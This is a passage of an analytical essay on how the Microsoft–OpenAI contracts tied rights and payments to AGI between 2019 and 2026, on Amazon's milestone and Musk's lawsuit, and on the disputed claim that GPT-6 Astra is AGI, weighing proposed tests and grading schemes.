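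OpenAI had good reasons to wait. A board that declared AGI under the Charter definition could expect a lawsuit, and would have to defend the word "most" in court while its models still made elementary mistakes. OpenAI would also be fighting a company it depended on heavily. Wetter acknowledged in court that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit business and held approval rights over major transactions. The second route would not have freed OpenAI quickly either, if Wired was right that Microsoft had to agree to a finding of sufficient AGI.

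The clause could be valuable to OpenAI even if it never declared AGI. To use invented numbers, suppose that access to OpenAI's newest models until 2030 was worth $40 billion to Microsoft, and that Microsoft saw a 15% chance of OpenAI declaring AGI early and winning in court. Microsoft's expected loss would be 0.15 × $40 billion, or $6 billion, so it should have been willing to give up something worth nearly that much to remove the clause, even if it thought AGI was decades away. This example shows why a provision that executives had dismissed in 2019 became expensive once AGI seemed at all possible.

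By mid-2025, OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit business so that it could eventually sell shares to the public, and it needed Microsoft's consent. The Decoder reports that Microsoft withheld consent because it wanted the AGI clause removed. Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025) also describes this demand, which OpenAI had so far refused. That October, the companies reached a deal that abolished the profit caps and assigned an independent panel to verify any declaration of AGI.

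## From an expert panel to fixed dates

Neither company appears to have published the October 2025 contract, but OpenAI (2025) posted a joint summary of it, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, on October 28. The contract still let OpenAI declare AGI but required an independent expert panel to verify the declaration. Previously, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide.

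The agreement also divided Microsoft's rights, so that AGI would end some of them and leave others alone.

| Right or limit | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | After 2032, with or without AGI |
| Microsoft's exclusivity, both in that licence and as the only cloud company offering OpenAI's models to developers | "Until" AGI |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first |
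| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Limits on the computing power behind any AGI that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology | On a declaration of AGI |

Microsoft's most valuable right, the use of OpenAI's models in its own products, therefore no longer depended on AGI. A declaration of AGI could still have cost Microsoft a lot of money, but less than the full amount of the lost payments. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the deal, so it would have kept roughly a quarter of any revenue share that OpenAI stopped paying.

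The summary ties different rights to AGI itself, to a declaration of AGI and to the panel's verification. If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had disagreed, then under a literal reading the limits on Microsoft's computing power would have ended but the revenue share would have continued. The companies could have argued either way about exclusivity. The contract itself may define these triggers more precisely.

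Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which it had reportedly lacked. The computing limits applied only if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI, and they were well above what developers were then using to train leading models. Such a limit is another proxy, because it measures the computing used to train a system instead of what the system can do. A developer with a more efficient training method could build AGI without reaching the limit.

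### What the panel had to go on

The companies did not define AGI for the panel, give it any criteria or say who would sit on it, as The Decoder complained the following week in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. Nobody is known to have joined the panel afterwards.

The missing definition mattered because OpenAI had described AGI in very different ways. Its 2019 contract with Microsoft used the Charter's wording. When OpenAI announced the partnership that year, it described a system that would master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". Software that did most office jobs slightly better than the people who now do them might satisfy the contract but would fall far short of the announcement. Fortune's paraphrase of OpenAI's definition is easier to meet than either. It covers only cognitive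 tasks, and the system need only do them "as well or better than a human", whereas the Charter requires it to outperform people.

The panel would also have needed a standard of proof. If five experts tested a system and each thought there was a 70% chance that it was AGI, they would unanimously verify the declaration under a "more likely than not" standard but unanimously reject it under "beyond reasonable doubt".

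The panel's decision could also depend on who its members are. Parties to an arbitration often name one arbitrator each and let those two pick a third, who in practice decides any close case. An economist in that role might ask for employment data, while a computer scientist might ask for benchmark scores. The summary doesn't cover how much access the experts would have had to OpenAI's systems or how long they could take to decide.

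Even a well-chosen panel would have protected Microsoft only from a false declaration of AGI. The panel would meet only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so if OpenAI built AGI and kept quiet, the experts would never have been consulted. OpenAI would then have had to keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, with no end date. But a company might accept that cost to avoid attention from regulators.

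The Decoder concludes that the companies with the most at stake were "the ones making the call". That overstates their control if the panel was independent, though no outsider could have checked whether it was. The article also finds it hypocritical that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and that Satya Nadella of Microsoft had dismissed self-awarded AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Nadella's view fits the contract better than The Decoder allows, because someone who thinks a company's own claim to AGI is worthless has a good reason to want outside experts to check it.

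### A date and a cap

The arrangement lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published identical summaries of an amended agreement. The summaries don't use the term AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

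The companies did not publish the cap. The Information put it at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. If the revenue share is 20%, as previously reported, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue.

A hypothetical example shows how the change affected the AGI risk. Suppose that from the start of 2027 OpenAI has revenue of $50 billion a year and therefore owes Microsoft $10 billion a year, and that no earlier payments count towards the cap. The table gives Microsoft's total receipts from 2027 onwards.

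| Panel verifies AGI at the end of | Under the October 2025 terms | Under the April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $10 billion | $38 billion |
| 2030 | $40 billion | $38 billion |
| 2035 | $90 billion | $38 billion |

Under the October terms, Microsoft's income from OpenAI depended on when AGI arrived and on whether a panel of about five outside experts agreed that it had. Under the April terms, it depends on OpenAI's revenue, which accountants can check. The payments can no longer continue for a very long time because AGI is late, which would have benefited Microsoft, or end very soon because it is early, which would have benefited OpenAI.

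The cap is still weakly tied to progress in AI. If OpenAI's systems became so useful that its revenue jumped to $200 billion a year, its payments would reach the $38 billion cap within a year and end well before 2030. But unlike the 2023 profit test, the cap depends only on money already paid.

Each company also gained something that had little to do with AGI. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they still go to Microsoft's Azure first in most cases. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave up its share of Microsoft's revenue in exchange, betting that business customers would buy more if they could use the cloud they already had. Google was also studying whether it could work with OpenAI. Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI that share, and it kept its stake in OpenAI, so it will benefit if OpenAI's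 sales grow.

The April summary omits two October terms that depended on AGI: Microsoft's access to research methods and the limits on its computing power. If the companies kept those terms unchanged, the panel could still have a small role. But Greg Brockman said in September that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger, which suggests that the companies changed or dropped them.

### AGI in commercial hands

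In 2019 OpenAI licensed only its pre-AGI technology, so that no investor would control AGI. The October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's licence to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not explain what those guardrails were, and the April summary omits the phrase. If OpenAI builds AGI before 2033, Microsoft and any other cloud company OpenAI chooses to work with can sell it.

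A cap on investors' returns was supposed to serve the same purpose. In its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI listed that cap among the features of its structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome, together with the Charter's promise to assist a rival instead of racing it. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap on returns. (The cap in the April amendment is a different thing, a limit on revenue payments to Microsoft.)

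OpenAI can reply that its worry was always one company controlling AGI, and that a non-exclusive licence addresses this better than the old clause did. Altman made a similar argument on his blog in April 2026. He compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and wrote that the answer was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring, according to Euronews (2026). This argument has some merit, because under the old clause a declaration of AGI would have taken the system away from Microsoft and left it with OpenAI, which is also a company with investors. But the 2019 licence was written to withhold AGI from commercial use, which is very different from selling it through several large cloud companies.

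### Comparing the designs

Over seven years the companies used, or at least agreed to, four ways of deciding when Microsoft's rights would change.

| Design | Clarity | Openness to gaming | Closeness to the concept of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board decides (2019) | Clear who decides, unclear by what standard | High, because OpenAI gains from the answer | Close, if the board is honest |
| Ability to earn about $100 billion (2023) | Clear figure, but it depends on a forecast | Moderate, through prices, costs and projections | Weak |
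| Expert panel (October 2025) | Clear procedure, undisclosed standard | Lower, though OpenAI controls the timing | Potentially the closest |
| Date and cap (April 2026) | Very clear | Low | None |

A fixed date can't produce a false positive or a false negative because it doesn't test for AGI. It is the best design for a company that mainly wants to know when its payments stop, but it can't serve the clause's original purpose of keeping AGI out of commercial hands.

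Fixed dates can also be gamed. OpenAI could finish a remarkable model in 2032 and delay its release until January 2033, after Microsoft's licence has expired. The October terms partly addressed this by classifying models meant only for internal use as research, which Microsoft could access, but that access was due to end no later than the end of 2030.

The companies could have designed a better panel than the one they announced. They could have published the definition and the standard of proof, named the experts before anyone knew how they would rule, guaranteed the experts access to the system, and let either Microsoft or OpenAI call them in. They could also have given every right a final date, as they did for research methods, to limit the harm from a bad ruling. If the panel wrongly verified AGI at the end of 2029, Microsoft would lose one year of access to those methods. The revenue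 share had no final date to limit the loss.

All of this would have taken more negotiation and left both companies exposed to a decision that neither controlled, so it isn't surprising that they preferred fixed dates.

### Musk's claim about GPT-4

Meanwhile, Elon Musk, who had donated $38 million to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, had sued in 2024 to get a court to decide whether OpenAI had already reached AGI. His complaint claimed that GPT-4, released the year before, "is an AGI algorithm" and so fell outside the exclusive licence Microsoft had obtained in September 2020. The Decoder notes that he made the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but doesn't know first-hand.

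In a later version of the complaint, which appears in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, Musk asked the court to declare the whole licence void. Failing that, he asked it to rule that GPT-4, GPT-4T, GPT-4o and OpenAI's other "next generation large language models" were AGI and that Microsoft had no right to them.

Musk's claim about GPT-4 was weak under the wording of the 2019 contract. He argued that the model reasoned better than an average human, which The Decoder disputes, citing its poor results on the GAIA benchmark. But the contract required a "highly autonomous" system, and even excellent reasoning would not have made GPT-4 one. In 2023, it mostly answered one message at a time and needed a person to decide what to do with the answer. The request about "next generation" models was harder to dismiss because it would have covered systems that nobody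 had built when Musk's lawyers wrote it.

The complaint made a better point about who was deciding. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors left. In a passage reproduced on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Musk alleged that Altman had picked the new directors with Microsoft's blessing, and that they were "ill equipped by design" to judge independently whether OpenAI had attained AGI. Whether or not that was true of these directors, letting one party decide has a weakness, because a board under Microsoft's influence might never declare AGI. Nadella testified that he had objected to two candidates for the board and suggested another who later joined, but that the board could have ignored him, GeekWire reports.

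The court did not rule on any of this. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021 and had three years to bring a case, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory (Fortune, 2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that substantial evidence supported it and that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Musk loses OpenAI court battle* reports that the claims against Microsoft failed as a result. Musk said he would appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

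The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against GPT-4 being AGI. By then, the question had also lost most of its practical importance for newer models, because Microsoft's licence had covered AGI since the October 2025 agreement.

### Amazon's redacted milestone

In February 2026, while Microsoft's AGI terms were still in force, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Two days before the announcement, The Information reported that $35 billion of the investment would depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a stock market listing. Reuters relayed the report in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), noting that the terms were still under negotiation.

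Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, commits Amazon to buy the remaining $35 billion of shares once OpenAI meets "specified milestones" or lists its shares in the United States, whichever happens first. The attached contract calls meeting the milestones a "Mandatory Funding Event". OpenAI must notify Amazon within two business days of the event, and Amazon then has five business days to pay. The public copy replaces the definition of the event with three asterisks.

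The milestone may have been AGI, some narrower technical result or a commercial target. On the day of the announcement, a CNBC interviewer asked Altman whether any of the new deals had AGI terms. He replied, "We're not doing new deals that, like, you know, stop when AGI gets reached" (CNBC transcript, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speak*, 2026). GeekWire took this as a sign that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause. But Altman ruled out only deals that end at AGI, so his answer is also consistent with The Information's description of a deal in which AGI would release more money.

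If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI would again have had a reason to declare it early, because doing so would have brought in $35 billion. Amazon would have had strong reason to want a strict definition, and possibly someone other than OpenAI to decide whether it had been met.

Nobody had to settle the question, because Amazon was free to buy the shares at any time. By July 31, 2026, it had paid the full $50 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for the final payments. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had met neither condition. According to that report, Amazon agreed to pay in full after the April amendment allowed OpenAI to use other cloud providers. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over the Amazon partnership. The payment is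 therefore evidence about cloud contracts, not a sign that Amazon thought OpenAI had reached AGI.

### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to help a rival that comes close to AGI. The promise is not a contract, and no other company could easily enforce it, but its trigger is unusual because it depends on a forecast rather than on AGI already existing. OpenAI suggests that a typical condition for stepping aside would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

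The forecast would need a definition of AGI and a forecaster, which the Charter does not name. By the latest Metaculus medians, a system that passes the weak question's tests was less than two years away in the second half of 2026, and one that passes the strong question's tests was about four years away. OpenAI could therefore decide whether the date was close enough by choosing which set of tests to use. It would also judge for itself whether the rival was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious".

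When several companies are close together, the threshold may not be met even if one of them is likely to build AGI soon. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of four equally advanced rivals will build AGI within two years. Each has a 20% chance of being that company, so none reaches 50%, and OpenAI can keep competing with all four. The promise works best when a single project is far ahead, but OpenAI adopted it out of concern that the last stage of development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In a close race, the typical condition might not be met until one company had nearly finished.

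OpenAI may have abandoned the promise anyway. Euronews reports that the principles Altman published in April 2026 leave it out and put less emphasis on AGI. But the Charter on OpenAI's website still included the promise that August, and it is unclear which document the company would follow.

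## The dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

By September 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether it had built AGI, but people still argued about it. Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" at Astra's launch on September 3, and by September 8 Nvidia's Jensen Huang had gone further, declaring that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

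Neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points this out and tries to supply what was missing by comparing Astra's public results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. The society runs a conference and a journal on AGI.

### Astra and the proposed tests

Astra did best on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games without instructions. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, and it scored close to 100% with OpenAI's own harness. But ARC Prize warns that even a near-perfect score should not count as proof of AGI.

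OpenAI's other published results are uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages are not scores for general intelligence. A score of 41% on a very hard benchmark could be better than most people would manage, but there is no way to tell without a human score for comparison.

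The society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the older proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from how they built it. A newer model would probably do at least as well as its predecessors, but that is less certain for conversation than for mathematics, because GPT-4.5's success at passing for human depended heavily on the persona researchers gave it.

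Nobody had directly tested Astra on some other abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence. The society's list includes making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, doing paid jobs, and the Robot Student Test, in which a robot earns a university degree. No system could have earned a degree in the week between Astra's release and the comparison. The missing results are therefore not failures, but they leave large parts of the claim that Astra is AGI without evidence.

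### Ten tasks chosen in advance

The society's list also includes ten tasks from a bet that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made in December 2024, 20 months before Astra. Marcus was a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, and Brundage was a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. They agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

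They describe four tasks as suitable for ordinary adults, two for experts and four for the most capable people. The table assigns those levels to the tasks in the order of their list.

| Task | Human level |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot twists and the characters' motives | Ordinary adult |
| Answer similar questions about a new novel, beyond what the text states outright | Ordinary adult |
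| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing anything | Ordinary adult |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from a plain-language description | Expert |
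| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Most capable people |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Most capable people |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries that change a field | Most capable people |
| Convert mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check | Most capable people |

A system that did all six tasks on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do would still fail, because the pass mark is eight. It would also have to do at least two of the last four tasks. One reader commented that the books, screenplays and discoveries were "verging on 'super' intelligence" and that Marcus had got a good deal.

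The bet deals better than most criteria with tests that nobody runs. A task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, even if nobody has built a product that does it. Both men must accept the judges, who can consult anyone and take months to decide. The judges also have "broad discretion", which they will need to decide what counts as Pulitzer-calibre.

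If AI manages eight tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if the chance of success is above 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%. Marcus comes out ahead on average if the chance is any lower, so he could have accepted the bet while thinking that AI would probably succeed.

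The day before Astra's release, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that the number of tasks AI had completed was "approximately zero". The next day, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them. Both assessments come from Marcus, who is a party to the bet, and not from its judges.

A neutral judge might have been more generous within days, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said Astra had then put the proof into a form that a computer could check. A solution to the problem is arguably a discovery of Nobel calibre, although a judge could ask whether it changed the field. Astra's work on the proof is relevant to the last task, but the bet's later clarification suggests testing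 an AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which it has to get right.

Marcus had other reasons for doubt besides the count. He called Astra impressive and a genuine advance, and was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games it played, which he had long argued AI would need to do. But he thought the key question was how robust that ability was. He expected Astra to do best where software can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He hadn't tested the model, and he called this prediction very tentative. He also complained that enthusiasts had been given early access and sceptics had not.

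### The case that AGI has arrived

Huang's declaration is weak evidence that Astra is AGI, though he could still be right. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that the declaration was his second of the year, after one that cited the popularity of AI agents. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with another 400,000 on the way, so Huang benefits when people believe that such models are historic.

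Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a much stronger argument in a *Nature* commentary in February 2026, seven months before Astra. The four academics' fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the main steps of their argument.

They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases without one. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it despite being superhuman at arithmetic. People infer that others understand from conversation and from how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and the four argue that the same kind of evidence should count for machines.

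They then sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson, who summarised the commentary for the University of California. The lowest tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. The four conclude that the best language models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third because hardly any humans reach it, and nobody concludes from this that other people lack general intelligence.

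That last point is hard to rebut, and it counts against the four hardest tasks on Marcus and Brundage's list. If a person who will never write a prize-winning novel is generally intelligent, it seems unfair to require a machine to write one.

The argument is weaker where it treats some human abilities as unnecessary for general intelligence. The four answer the objection that language models have no body by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, observed that they had defined general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismissed some of those things as an "anthropocentric bias". *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that the commentary moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms were equivalent. A system could have general intelligence, as a clever teenager does,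 without being able to do almost all the mental work that people do, so evidence of general intelligence doesn't by itself show that a system meets the more specific definition of AGI.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to relying on behaviour at all. In principle, an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible input could pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. This hardly matters for a forecasting question, since a table that performed the required tasks would satisfy the criteria. Maudlin's more important point is that a human's answer is strong evidence of what else that person can do, while the same answer from a machine may be much weaker evidence of its other abilities.

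If the four academics are right, Astra was not the first AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had put the date even earlier, in a 2023 essay on the language models of that time. The dates given by people who think AGI has arrived therefore differ by three years. Musser explains Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's reasoning in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A model trained only to predict the next word must learn a lot about the world, and can then do many things that nobody trained it to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and an early chatbot was general but not very good.

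### What they disagree about

*OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast a few days before the launch. The post appears to be machine-written, so the quotations may not be exact, but they fit Altman's remark in 2025 that the term was not very useful.

Hanna and Bender, who are critics of the AI industry, had also called the term vague in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). They argued that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of whoever is trying to build it. They can agree with Altman that the term is unclear and still disagree with him about whether OpenAI deserves the money it raises.

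People who define AGI differently can go on disagreeing about any system, however capable, as traders did about the Ukrainian president's suit. The disagreement over Astra therefore doesn't prove that AGI has not arrived. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) concludes that it does, on the grounds that a real AGI would have ended the argument. It is more useful to separate the points in dispute, because only some of them are about Astra.

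Some parts of the dispute are questions of fact, such as whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar video game or write a long program without bugs. More testing would settle these if the testers agreed on the harness and had access to the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that independent researchers and benchmark creators doubted whether Astra's record scores showed general intelligence, because the scores relied on heavily optimised prompts. Marcus's sceptical forecast is also a factual claim and could turn out to be wrong.

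No test can settle which humans to compare Astra with. Chen and his colleagues think matching one reasonably capable person is enough. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, requires human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which Bauschard (2026) describes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* as training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity.

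Nearly everyone alive would fail the Einstein Test. It makes sense only if "human-level" means everything any human mind has ever done, which is a standard for humanity as a whole. Comments by Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, show how far apart the standards are. He told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He meant this as a criticism, but matching an accomplished scientist at the tasks he gives it is more than the lower standard requires.

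Reliability is partly a question of fact and partly one of standards. Huxiu reports that Astra can complete 12 hours of independent work with 50% reliability, but only 70 minutes with 80%. If it were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, a success rate of 80% at 70 minutes would imply a rate at 12 hours of

0.8^(720 ÷ 70) ≈ 0.10, or about 10%.

The reported rate is five times as high. The most likely explanation is that Astra's failures depend more on the kind of task than on its length, so it completes some very long jobs and fails at some short ones. An employer would therefore find it hard to predict which jobs need checking.

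Chen and his colleagues reply to complaints that language models invent facts by pointing out that people also confidently state false memories. A Daily Nous reader gave the good reply that a philosophy professor who is asked a hard question can usually say roughly where the answer may be wrong. Those warnings could be checked against the professor's actual mistakes. The reader thought a language model's errors were completely unpredictable, which is probably too strong for current models. Still, a standard for AGI could reasonably cover how accurately a system can flag its likely errors as well as how often it is right.

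Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved time off without proper thought, and lost $62,000 in the first four months. Astra was a week old when the article appeared, so earlier models must have run the shop for nearly all of that time. The case still illustrates how a system that can do each part of a job may do the whole job poorly.

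People often conflate two objections about learning. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to consume the entire internet before it can reason. Chen and his colleagues had already answered this kind of objection, arguing that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who needed only one.

The reply doesn't work against the other objection, that a model fails to learn from the work it is doing. Astra invented its own compact notation for the games in ARC-AGI-3, but Huxiu reports that it discarded the notation afterwards and could not build on it in later tasks. A new employee with the same problem would be as inexperienced after a year as on the first day, and most people would count that as a serious gap in general ability. A harness that stores notes can partly fill that gap.

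The disagreement over physical ability is mostly about the definition, since nobody claims that Astra can assemble a model Ferrari. Marcus and Brundage left tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen out of their bet, partly so that slow progress in hardware would not decide it. Marcus, the best-known sceptic, requires no more physical ability than the academics who think AGI is here.

How much of the Navier–Stokes result counts as evidence depends on what "it" refers to in "Is it AGI?" OpenAI says an internal model found the proof and Astra formalised it. AGI Society warns that abilities shown by several of a company's systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. Only the formalisation can count towards whether Astra is AGI, but both models' work could count towards whether OpenAI has AGI, which OpenAI's Charter seems to allow because it refers to "systems". The Marcus–Brundage bet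 takes a middle position, forbidding ten completely separate systems but allowing some tailoring to each task, because a person would also watch a few films before writing a screenplay.

Bauschard concluded the day after the launch that Astra was "proto-AGI". He thought that it might mark the start of an AGI era, but that it had not shown robust human-level intelligence across real life or superiority at most economically valuable work. That seems a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but it depends on fairly strict answers to the questions about standards and reliability, and Chen and his colleagues would choose more lenient ones.

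### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by rejecting each test once a machine passes it. There is some truth in this. Musser writes that as programs learned to play chess and Go and then to hold conversations, the field kept redrawing the boundary so that humans and machines stayed on different sides.

But rejecting a test can be reasonable, because passing one is useful mainly as a sign of other abilities, and a test that is a good sign in people may be a poor one in machines. Mitchell, the computer scientist, told Scientific American that a machine can't necessarily do what a human with a similar exam score could do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of people who pass an accountancy exam can go on to handle a real client's accounts, but only 20% of AI systems that pass can do so. Dropping the exam as a test of machines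 would then correct a mistake, and employers could sensibly keep using it for people.

Timing is one of four kinds of evidence that help to tell a correction from an excuse. Douglas Hofstadter warned about the Winograd schemas eight years before a program scored 90% on them, so nobody can fairly accuse him of inventing the objection afterwards. Late objections are more suspicious, but they aren't always dishonest, because some flaws become visible only when a machine exploits them.

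The most important evidence is how the system does on closely related tasks. If it passes the original test but fails when the wording changes, or can't explain answers that any successful human could explain, the test didn't measure what its designers intended, as happened with the Winograd schemas. If the system also does well on the related tasks, rejecting the test looks like an excuse.

It also helps to ask whether the critic would apply the new standard to people. Chen and his colleagues stress this point, and it is a good objection to anyone who first asked for an ordinary person's abilities and now asks for Nobel Prize-winning work. A critic who drops one test should also be willing to name another and say beforehand what result would change their mind.

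Marcus does well by these standards. He published his tasks long before Astra, taking them from proposals he had made in 2023 and 2024. He also agreed on a pass mark and the judges' powers with somebody who expected him to lose. The known changes since then don't look self-serving. The clarification about obituary quality makes that task somewhat harder, but the one about mathematical proofs makes its task easier. If AI completes eight tasks by the end of 2027 and Marcus still denies that it is general, the accusation will be justified.

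ARC Prize is a less clear case. It has kept its definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill as efficiently as a human, through several versions of its benchmark, and replacing a solved benchmark while keeping the definition is reasonable. But according to Bauschard, its co-founder Mike Knoop now sees invention as the main remaining gap, and ARC-AGI-4 will focus on it. Inventing new concepts and research programmes is not obviously part of learning skills as efficiently as an ordinary human does. If ARC Prize required this for AGI, it would be raising the standard as well as improving the test.

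The standard for AGI can also become easier to meet. In 2019 OpenAI likened AGI to Curie, Turing and Bach combined, but in 2026 its president accepted an "era" that people might recognise in hindsight, a claim that Bauschard notes is hard to prove false. Musser observes that the leading AI companies are now trying to erase the distinction between humans and machines that the field used to protect. Critics should ask these companies what result would count against their claim, just as sceptics are asked what would count against theirs.

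### Grades instead of a yes or no

Several researchers have proposed replacing the single threshold with a scale or a profile. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) rates systems on six levels of performance: "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (at least the 90th), "Virtuoso" (at least the 99th) and "Superhuman". It separately labels them narrow or general.

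This means that, in the argument about Astra, Agüera y Arcas can describe the models of 2023 as general and Hassabis can say they were far from the best human minds without contradicting each other. *Levels of AGI* rated ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI because it was equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

But Scientific American points out that the proposal doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many a system must do to count as general, or how to measure the human levels. Those choices can decide a system's rating. A system at the 95th percentile on 80 tasks and the 30th on another 20 would be rated expert if that required reaching the 90th percentile on most tasks, but wouldn't even be rated competent if it had to meet the standard on every task.

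*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad abilities, such as mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and speed, each worth up to 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, the weakness critics describe when they say that models don't learn on the job.

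A profile like this shows where a system falls short, so two people who disagree about whether it is AGI can still agree about what it lacks. The total is less informative because it depends on the weights. If ten abilities count equally, a system with full marks for nine and none for long-term memory would score 90%. If memory counted for 30%, the same system would score 70%. Equal weights are simple, but there is no particular reason to think speed matters exactly as much as reasoning. The total can also hide a weakness that makes a system unsuitable for most jobs, as the average score on MMLU does.

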